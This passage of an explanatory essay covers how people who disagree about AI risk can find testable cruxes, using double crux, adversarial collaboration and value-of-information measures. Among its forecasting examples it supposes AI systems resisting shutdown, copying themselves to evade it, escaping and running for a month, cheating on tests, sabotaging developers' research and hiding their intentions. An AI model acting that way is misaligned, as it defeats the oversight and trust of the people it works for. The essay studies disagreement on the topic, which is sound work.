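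By this standard, Maya's excuse is good if she can get a new prediction from it, such as how capable a model must be before it starts deceiving people. Astronomers did this with Uranus when they worked out where to look for Neptune. But Lakatos also thought critics should be lenient with young traditions, which may need decades to produce anything. He set no deadline, so his standard is better for comparing two views than for deciding when to abandon one.

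Predictions can also be too vague to be proved wrong. In 2025 the chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, list this as a sign that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that Hitler was human, so the outburst fits human drives better. Both sides can claim the episode because neither "alien drives" nor "human drives" implies a specific probability that a chatbot will praise Hitler. "Society will adapt" is just as hard to disprove if nobody says how fast or how well.

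Finally, the two sides may be picturing different events. Maya and Tom might both give a 25% chance to "a serious AI accident" by 2030, while Maya imagines an AI that resists being switched off and Tom imagines a software fault that grounds flights for a day. They would discover this by writing down what counts as a serious accident. A difference in how people organize their thinking is harder to spot. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of Arjun, who thinks in terms of "institutional competence", and Bernice, who thinks about each crisis separately. They could agree on the chance that a government handles the next crisis well. If it does, Arjun will become more hopeful about later crises, but Bernice may not.

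### How much can people expect to change their minds?

Even if the two sides avoid all these problems, a confident person will struggle to name a near-term event that is likely to change her mind much. This follows from a basic rule of probability. Write U for the ultimate question, here whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and E for some earlier event. Then

P(U) = P(E) × P(U | E) + P(not E) × P(U | not E)

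where P(U | E) is the chance of U given that E happens. For Maya and the escaped AI, this is 0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 14% = 20%. Her present belief is the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the average came out at 25%, she would already have reason to believe 25%. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale, and Pruss (2023) applies the term to the beliefs of anyone who follows Bayes' theorem.

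Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of U at 0.1%, and let r be the chance she gives to later putting it at 1% or more. Her probability can't go below zero in the other cases, so the average of her later probabilities is at least r × 1%. That average has to equal 0.1%, so r can be at most 10%. In general, someone who now puts the probability at p can give at most a p/t chance to later putting it at t or more. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

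This leaves the sceptic with few strong cruxes. She can give at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching Maya's 20%, so she must consider anything that would bring her that far very unlikely. An event she thinks is as likely as not can at most double her probability, to 0.2%. The same limit applies to people almost certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99% or lower.

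Maya has much more room. She could consistently think there is an 80% chance that her probability of catastrophe will later be 1% or below, as long as she expects to become almost certain of catastrophe otherwise. So Maya isn't necessarily more open-minded than the sceptic just because she can list several plausible events that would change her mind and the sceptic can list only far-fetched ones.

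The limit doesn't stop the sceptic from changing her mind a great deal if something far-fetched happens. A woman who is 99.9% sure that her house isn't on fire would change her mind as soon as she saw flames, but she doesn't expect to see any. It would be worrying if the sceptic couldn't name anything that would convince her.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their 2023 study of worried experts and sceptics, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues argue that if two people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question whose answer they should expect to shrink the disagreement much. If there were, they would already disagree less. The researchers also suggest looking for "red and green flags", which are very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view.

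People can use the limit to check their own estimates. In May 2023 Carlsmith took as an example the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of a one-in-five-million chance of catastrophe, though Thorstad doubts that such estimates make much sense. Someone who believes that estimate can give at most a one-in-50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. Carlsmith imagined such a person trying a future GPT-6, being impressed, and starting to feel that 1% was about right. Anyone who makes that jump has either seen something they would have thought nearly impossible beforehand or, much more likely, started with too low a number.

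Carlsmith caught a similar mistake of his own. He had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these implied that once such AI existed, he would put the danger at only about 8%. He realized that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted, and decided that 5% was too low. Expecting a future reaction is a reason to change an estimate now only if the person also expects to endorse that reaction. A nervous flyer who knows she will panic on the plane has no reason to think today that the plane is more likely to crash.

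Under this rule, a person can think her estimate will probably rise, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a boat going down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If it is there, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign that says so after a mile. So she is 80% confident that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. If she does see the sign, her estimate will drop to zero. The average of these two estimates, weighted by probability, is still 8%.

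A mild sceptic about AI who thinks AGI will probably arrive and will probably be harmless should also expect to grow a little more worried as it gets closer. But if his estimate of the chance of harm jumps to 50%, he has to explain what he saw that he hadn't expected.

### Is a view empty if it predicts nothing unusual soon?

Barnett and colleagues think a theory about dangerous AI is effectively unfalsifiable if its only testable predictions are about future superhuman systems. They also object to explaining away friendly behavior as a pretense. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

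Part of this objection applies to both sides. If Maya and Tom expect the same things until 2030, nothing that happens before then will favor Tom's view either. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination, which means that the evidence so far can't settle which of two theories is right, though later evidence might. Tom can still argue that Maya needs better evidence because no earlier technology has wiped out humanity. They can have that argument now, because it is about how likely her view is before any new evidence comes in.

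People can also predict where something will end up without predicting how it will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't guess whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident it will reach the airport. He could also bet on the chess champion Garry Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster without predicting any of Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly about superhuman AI, and Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their comparison with an ice cube melting in hot water.

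These predictions depend on knowing what someone wants and how able they are to get it. The passenger has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well and knows the city. Kasparov's supporters know that he wants to win and have seen him do it many times. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI pursue a goal, and Maya and Tom disagree about what such an AI would want and whether it could get it. The examples show that Maya's kind of prediction can be reasonable, but she needs separate arguments that AI is a similar case.

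The passenger can also find out that he was wrong. If the plane is about to leave and the car is still heading away from the airport, he should be much less confident, and if the plane takes off without him, his prediction has failed. Maya should likewise tell Tom what would show that she was wrong. She could make a conditional prediction, for example that if AI takes over most AI research and developers keep training it with today's methods, outside testers will catch a leading model sabotaging its developer's work within two years. Nobody can check this until AI does most of the research, but writing it down now would stop her from deciding afterwards what counts as evidence. Or she could commit to lowering her probability below 2% if AIs run most large companies for ten years without any serious attempt to seize control.

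Maya also has to lower her estimate when the news is good. Carlsmith remembers a worried person saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That violates the averaging rule. If a bad test result has a 10% chance and would raise Maya's estimate from 20% to 38%, a good result has to lower it to 18%. Tom has the same obligations. If he says society will adapt, he should say what failure to adapt would look like and by when he would expect to see it.

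## How do opponents find a crux and agree on a test in advance?

A crux is a belief or future event that would change someone's view of the main question if it turned out differently than they expect. Most people can name a few of their own, but those may not matter to their opponents. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, teaches a procedure called double crux for finding a crux that both people share. The two people have to disagree about the shared crux, and each has to be willing to change sides on the main question if the other turns out to be right about it.

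CFAR uses the example of school uniforms. One person wants them because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks uniforms have no such effect. If each would change their mind about uniforms after learning they were wrong about this effect, they can stop arguing about uniforms in general and find out what happened in schools that introduced them.

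The procedure has five steps.

1. The two people state what they disagree about and define their terms. If they differ only in how confident they are, they give probabilities.
2. Each of them separately lists what would change their mind.
3. They compare the lists and look for a belief that appears on both.
4. They turn that belief into something they could observe, and imagine each possible result to check that it really would move them.
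5. If it wouldn't, or if they can't observe it, they repeat the steps with the new belief as the main question.

In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to hide their cruxes. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes someone hiding the crux among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others. Double crux only works if both people are willing to say where they could be wrong. Sabien counts it as a success when they accept the same if-then statements. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms only if uniforms prevent bullying, and still disagree about whether uniforms prevent it.

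### From a slogan to a dated question

Suppose Maya says that AI will take everyone's job, and Tom replies that people said the same about looms. "Everyone's job" is too vague to test, so they agree to use the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which has been about 80% in recent years. Maya gives a 60% chance that the share will be below 70% in December 2031, and Tom gives 5%.

Then they write their lists. Maya would worry less if customers refused to deal with machines, if most firms used AI to help their staff instead of replacing them, or if people who lost their jobs to AI soon found others. Tom would worry more if companies with almost no employees started driving ordinary ones out of business, or if people who lost their jobs to AI stayed unemployed. Both lists include what happens to people after AI takes their jobs.

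To make that observable, they need a group of workers, a wage and a date. Their first question is whether at least 70% of American customer service workers who lose their jobs in 2027 will have another job, at 80% or more of their old pay, by the end of 2028. Maya imagines that the answer is yes but isn't reassured, because these people might have moved to other office jobs that AI will take over a year later. So they change the date to 31 December 2029 and name the survey that will decide the answer.

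Tom now gives a 90% chance of a yes, and Maya gives 30%. After a yes, Maya would lower her 60% to 25%, and Tom would lower his 5% to 2%. After a no, she would raise hers to 75%, and he would raise his to 32%. They would still disagree either way, but by less than they do now.

### When the lists don't overlap

Nina, a programmer, and Omar, a historian, disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2050. Nina puts the chance at one in three, and Omar puts it at one in a hundred. Nina would worry less if researchers learned to read a model's goals, or if new models stopped cheating on their tests. Omar would start to worry if an AI killed hundreds of people and the government let its developer carry on as before.

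Nothing is on both lists, so no single observation on them would bring Omar's and Nina's views together. Omar has always assumed that AI systems will misbehave and that governments will step in, so better-behaved models would hardly affect his estimate. Nina thinks a capable enough AI would hide its intentions until no government could stop it, so a firm response to an early accident wouldn't comfort her much. They can still look into each other's cruxes separately, and CFAR thinks it is fine to work on one person's cruxes if the other has none to offer.

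Some people have no crux. Suppose a woman holds a belief because of ten separate pieces of evidence, each of which favors it by 3 to 2. If she started at even odds, they bring her to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If she then learns that one piece is worthless, she is still at 97%, and she would have to lose five to fall below 90%. CFAR suggests that people in this position say so and then continue in whatever way seems best. This position is probably common among people who have thought about AI risk for years. They may do better to discuss their reasons one at a time, starting with those they disagree about most.

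The evidence that double crux works is thin. Sabien says that it has not yet been formally studied. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* reports that it had not spread beyond people close to CFAR, and that people who met to practice it often had trouble finding anything to disagree about. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), a blogger describes trying it with a man called John. They agreed that their dispute hinged on whether their community's projects for teaching people to think better were making progress. John thought they were, and the blogger had seen no convincing evidence of it. They did not find an observation that would settle the question, so the dispute remained unresolved. Without a controlled comparison, it is hard to know whether the procedure helps or whether people willing to try it would have had a good conversation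 anyway.

### Maps of the argument

Other researchers have tried to collect the cruxes of the whole debate about AI risk. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) drew a diagram whose boxes contain questions, such as whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI. Arrows lead from each possible answer to the dangers and research plans it makes more plausible. The diagram leaves out premises that people working on AI safety mostly accept, since these couldn't explain why they disagree with each other.

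Whether the first AGI will act like a single agent with goals, or AI will be more like a large collection of separate services, looked to Cottier and Shah like a strong crux. People who expect an agent that resists correction tend to want something close to a proof of safety, while those who don't are more likely to think that developers can fix mistakes as they go. But Cottier and Shah also say that nobody had formalized "goal-directed", so two people could answer this question differently and still expect the same behavior. They would have to stop using the term before they could test anything. The diagram also concentrates on technical questions, so it would have been little help to Omar, whose cruxes are about governments.

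*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a successor to this diagram, based on a literature review and conversations with experts. The project's software can also take probabilities, which help show where a disagreement comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a powerful AI agent, that it has bad goals, and that nobody stops it. One expert gives these steps 90%, 60% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them to get about 22%. Another gives 80%, 50% and 2%, and gets 0.8%. If the second expert adopted either of the first two numbers, her total would stay below 1%. If she adopted the 40%, it would rise to 16%. So they should talk about whether anyone would stop the AI.

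Building such a model by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that extracts such probabilistic models from ordinary text.

### Letting language models look for cruxes

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to look for the sources of disagreement in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. One model divided the transcripts into single-topic passages. Two others separately summarized each passage and broke the speaker's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and the first model then merged their answers. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They also filled in unstated premises that the argument needed. The researchers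 then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find where the reasoning first diverged.

On extinction, the two sides disagreed mostly about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want. Optimists tended to think they can, while pessimists expected such a system to develop properties that its designers couldn't anticipate. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argued that developers can control an AI's behavior through its design, and that safety will improve gradually, as it did with jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can adequately control a superintelligent AI. On employment, the two sides disagreed about whether AI will follow earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs but created more. This is close to the crux that Maya and Tom found. Definitions and forecasts also came up, but the two sides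 disagreed little about values on either topic.

This last result is unsurprising for extinction, since few podcast guests would argue for it. The models all agreed with one another at least 75% of the time, but they may make the same mistakes. They also labeled LeCun's claim about control through design "factual", which in this scheme means only that he asserted it without arguing for it. A careless reader could mistake this claim, the main point in dispute, for an established fact. Nobody asked the guests whether they would change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about emergence, so emergence is only a candidate for a double crux.

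The two sides could test their disagreement. Before a company trains its next model, its engineers could write down a hundred predictions about how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and outside testers could later count how many fail. Someone who trusts in design might expect five failures, and someone who believes in emergence might expect forty.

### Designing the test together

Even when opponents agree on a crux, each may suspect the other of choosing a test that favors their own side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and run it with the help of a neutral arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* on a dispute that was partly about a word.

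Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, who sounds like a feminist. Many people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought people would stop making this mistake if asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities. He also thought some had read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who was either one or the other, so he proposed clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists". He and Kahneman predicted different results, and Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a list of replications, records that a 2021 study found the mistake again for Linda, though not for another character, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation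 about the wording.

Mellers and her colleagues thought they had invented the method. An *Erratum* (2001) published four months later stated that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

Opponents who work this way usually require each side to describe the other's view in terms the other accepts as fair. Otherwise a sceptic who thinks the worried camp expects AI to hate people might design a test for hatred, and no result would change a worried person's mind. They usually also agree in writing, before collecting any data, which results would count for and against each side. The arbiter settles arguments over the design and often has to keep the project moving. Some arbiters move the two sides into separate email threads when they get angry with each other. One arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was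 which, so that she couldn't favor anyone.

### Two theories of consciousness

One of the most ambitious adversarial collaborations compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across many of its regions, especially the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

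Supporters of both theories worked out their predictions with a group of neutral researchers known as the Cogitate consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, more than two years before the results appeared in *Nature*. Chalmers, whose method of elimination tests for verbal disputes, co-wrote both papers. The two sides made predictions about brain activity that instruments could detect, so they didn't have to agree on what consciousness is.

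*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity using magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull. The teams used a third of the data to refine their analysis and kept the rest for the test itself.

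| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person is seeing? | The prefrontal cortex must hold it | Mainly at the back | The back held it well; the prefrontal cortex held the kind of image but mostly not which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Activity at the back lasted; the prefrontal burst at the end was generally missing |
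| Which regions synchronize? | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | Areas at the back with each other, for as long as the image lasts | Some synchrony between frontal and early visual areas; no lasting synchrony at the back |

The written rules made these results harder to dispute. For example, a theory could pass on the first question only if its favored region revealed both the kind of image and which way it was facing. Each theory got something right but also failed a test that its supporters had helped write.

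### Do the losers ever concede?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports what 29 scholars from 13 projects said about their experience. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their minds, about ten reported a change, seven reported none, and twelve said it was complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough.

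The scholars otherwise spoke well of the method. Most found it harder than their usual work, mainly because they had to argue over every definition and measurement before they started. But most also thought the result was better than their other papers, and nobody thought it was worse. Serious quarrels were rare, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues had approached 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The scholars were also judging their own papers and reporting their own changes of mind.

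Critics can fairly complain that the losing side will reinterpret the results, as happened after the consciousness study. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this, pointing out that theorists could revise their claims about brain regions and keep the mathematical core of their theory, much as Lakatos described. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

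But the study left them fewer excuses. They can't easily blame weak instruments for the missing burst of activity, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared, and other regions responded when the images disappeared. They can still say that workspace theory never needed that burst, but its supporters predicted it in a plan that anyone can look up. Onlookers can learn from this even if no theorist changes sides. Supporters of both theories have also kept testing them together, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on monkeys and mice.

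People who disagree about AI can rarely run the experiment they need. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' 2023 collaboration on AI risk had to rely on forecasts. Other events can affect the outcome in the years before a forecast resolves, so it helps to write down the likely excuses in advance. If the customer service workers are still unemployed at the end of 2029, Tom could blame a recession. He and Maya could agree to cancel their question only if unemployment rises just as much among plumbers and nurses, whom AI is unlikely to have replaced by then. This would be better than cancelling it if national unemployment passes 7%, since Maya would object that AI itself could push it that high.

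## How is the worth of a crux measured?

Maya and Tom could list dozens of events that would change their minds about AI. To choose which ones to follow, they have to compare likely events that would barely change their views with unlikely events that would change them a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures for this. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief about the ultimate question, U. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between two people.

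### Value of information

In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues measured a crux's worth using the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave rain a 20% chance scores log 0.2, or about −0.70, if it rains, and log 0.8, or about −0.10, if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better. They chose this over counting percentage points, the simplest approach, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

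Suppose some news moves a woman's probability for U from 20% to 28%, and 28% is right. U then has a 28% chance of happening, in which case her new forecast scores 0.146 better than her old one. It has a 72% chance of not happening, in which case the new forecast scores 0.046 worse. Her average gain is 0.28 × 0.146 − 0.72 × 0.046, or about 0.008. Statisticians call this average gain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old one. It is zero if the belief stays the same, and it grows as the two beliefs move apart. For a new probability a and an old probability b, with logarithms to base 10,

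KL(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The VOI of a possible crux C is the average of this gain over the two ways C can turn out:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her 20% to 28%. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so she would drop to 15.7% if AI doesn't show this. The two divergences are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

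A question has a VOI of zero if neither answer would change the person's belief. In the data from the 2023 study, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a particular series of serious cyberattacks by 2030, and said her estimate of the risk would still be 3% if it happened.

### Percent of the maximum

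To judge whether 0.0045 is large, we can compare it with the highest VOI any question could have for Alice, that of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that the ball would show a catastrophe, which would improve her score from log 0.2 to zero, a gain of 0.699. There is an 80% chance that it would show none, for a gain of 0.097. Her expected gain is 0.217, which is also the entropy of U, the standard measure of how uncertain she is. The VOI of the question about AI copying itself is 2.08% of that maximum, similar to the better questions for the worried experts in the 2023 study.

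The maximum VOI depends on a person's starting probability. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and only about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. A sceptic's best crux can therefore have a much lower VOI than a mediocre question has for a worried person. Percent of the maximum corrects for this, and it also gives changes in small probabilities the weight Rosenberg and colleagues wanted. In percentage points, a change from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large as one from 0.1% to 0.2%. By KL divergence it is still about nine times as large. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% is larger only when each KL divergence is divided by its maximum, at about 4.9% against 0.8%.

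VOI is what information theorists call mutual information. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses it to help experts discover what they think. An expert might first give U a 10% chance, then think through one crux and give answers that imply 13%. The post treats this inconsistency as a sign that the crux was informative, but the inconsistency can inflate VOI. If the expert says 13% whether or not C happens, C is uninformative about U, yet the formula still gives a positive VOI because 13% differs from her original 10%. She changed her forecast because she thought harder, and any other question might have prompted her to do that. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for only three of the four numbers and calculating the last.

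VOI can also be low for events that would alarm people. Suppose Tom, who puts the risk at 1%, gives a 0.1% chance that an AI takes control of a country's army by 2030. If it happened, he would go to 10%. The VOI is only about 0.3% of his maximum because he is almost sure the event won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore list red flags like this one separately, along with reassuring green flags. A red flag can still be worth watching for if doing so takes little effort, just as people buy smoke detectors without expecting a fire.

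VOI depends entirely on a person's own beliefs, so a high score shows that an answer would change that person's mind, but not whether it should. For example, someone who thinks that the planets control history could give a very high VOI to next year's eclipse.

### Value of discrimination

To calculate VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how much two people disagree. They add up what each person would gain, in log score, by switching to the other's probability if the other were right. For probabilities a and b, this is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which simplifies to the difference between the probabilities times the logarithm of the ratio of their odds.

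VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

The two people may also disagree about P(C), so the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. Suppose Alice now gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Her odds are 99 and his are 1/99. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, which is 1, so the compromise is even odds, or 50%.

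| | Alice's chance of catastrophe | Bob's chance of catastrophe | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| If AGI comes | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If AGI doesn't come | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

The expected disagreement is half of 1.53. Subtracting it from their present disagreement of 1.28 gives a VOD of about 0.52, or 40% of the present disagreement. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, because the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, because they should disagree more.

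The compromise of 50% is a weak point because neither Alice nor Bob believes it. Alice is almost sure that AGI will come and that Bob will then agree with her. Bob is almost sure that it won't come, in which case he will drop to 0.4% while Alice stays at 60%. So on Bob's view, the question will probably widen their disagreement.

A convergent crux is almost perfect when two people agree on what the risk would be if an event happened and if it didn't, and disagree only about how likely the event is. In another of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. This crux's VOD is about 99% of the maximum possible, which equals their whole current disagreement.

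The same formulas can rank the four events that Maya and Tom considered earlier. Maya puts the risk at 20% and Tom at 1%.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Maya's VOI, percent of maximum | Tom's VOI, percent of maximum | VOD, percent of present disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes and keeps running for a month | 3.3% | 11.4% | 23% |
| Researchers learn to read a model's goals | 6.2% | 2.3% | −1.7% |
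| A novel written by AI wins a major prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A phone maker releases a new assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Maya only wanted to improve her own estimate, she should follow the research on reading models' goals. But that research won't help her and Tom agree, because both give it a 30% chance of succeeding and would change their estimates by roughly the same proportion in response. They would do better to watch for an escaped AI, because each expects that to move the other's estimate more than their own. Maya gives an escape a 40% chance, so she expects Tom's estimate to rise from 1% to 2.5% on average. Tom gives it a 10% chance, so he expects hers to fall from 20% to 15.5%.

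Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for bets in such gaps. They recalculate one person's VOI using the other person's probability for the crux. Maya expects Tom to learn more than three times as much from the escape question as he expects to, and she could offer to bet on it.

An escape would move Maya to 29% and Tom to 5.5%, widening the gap between them from 19 to 23.5 percentage points. Under VOD, this still counts as progress, because the ratio of her odds of catastrophe to his would fall from about 25 to seven. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety might care more about the gap in percentage points.

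### Conditional trees

The formulas only rank questions that someone has already come up with. To get better questions from experts, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 for the best questions. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

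Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that could happen by an early date, often 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and, if it happened, had to raise the probability of extinction a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, imagined that it had happened, and repeated the process for a later date. The interviewer drew the answers as a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows a probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

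The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with dates and rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction by AI, spent about a minute on each. They later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list, and rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 new questions on the final list were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative). The new questions with later dates were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

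The best new question averaged 6.34% of the maximum. It was whether, by 2050, AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts will then judge that the world's response hasn't made a repeat less likely. The best popular question, whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, averaged 0.28%. Popular questions about AI and films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The popular questions were easy to beat, since people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them and aren't usually looking for clues about extinction.

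The averages also depend heavily on individual forecasters. The best new question for 2030 was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster gave it about 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of their estimated extinction risk came from worlds in which the event happens. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence even about what these eight people think.

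A separate group of 11 worried experts rated some of the questions, with four to six people answering each. The question they rated highest was whether, in 2070, the world will still lack an AGI that passes tests of both ability and alignment. It averaged 14.7% of the maximum among them and 0.4% among the superforecasters. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well had tried to guess in advance which questions the experts would find informative. Their guesses for 2030 were poor, and the experts' second-highest-rated question was one that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list. People may need to ask their opponents what would change their minds rather than guess.

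Scores for single questions can't be added up, because the answers to two questions may give the same information. If an AI kills a million people, for example, people will probably already have seen some AI seize resources. So the researchers took four of the best questions and asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 10.7 times their current estimate if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did.

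While answering these questions, two of the superforecasters raised their overall estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The VOI scores therefore depend on estimates that can change this much within a year. The two may have been reacting to the news, since more than half a year had passed since the main survey. Or they may have been reacting to the exercise itself, in which case thinking carefully for an afternoon changed their estimates more than most of the events they were rating would have.

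McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the labor it takes. They needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less keen to rate questions than to suggest them. The researchers suggest asking for fewer events in each interview and turning only one or two of them into full forecasting questions. Many forecasters also got the arithmetic wrong at first, giving answers that made "C and U both happen" more likely than U alone, which is impossible. Nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds by as much as they say. The researchers could check by surveying the same people again in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

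### What "given that C happens" leaves open

Rosenberg and colleagues asked people for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could read this causally, as asking how the event in question would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. They could also read it evidentially, as asking what they would believe about the risk after learning that the event had happened, including whatever that reveals about the rest of the world. The researchers concluded from participants' written reasons that most had used the evidential reading.

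Their example is a set of AI regulations. The regulations might reduce the risk, but if the US government has passed them by 2030, AI has perhaps become frightening enough to make it act. Here is a made-up version with numbers:

| How AI turns out | Chance | Chance that the law passes | Risk of catastrophe without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
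| Fairly tame | 70% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The law reduces the risk whichever way AI turns out. But someone should put the risk at 23% after learning only that the law has passed, and at 5% after learning only that it hasn't, because the law mostly passes when AI is dangerous. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, the difference in risk would reflect only the law's effect. The risk would then be about 10% with the law and 13% without it. A legislator who voted against the law because of the 23% and 5% figures would make a catastrophe more likely.

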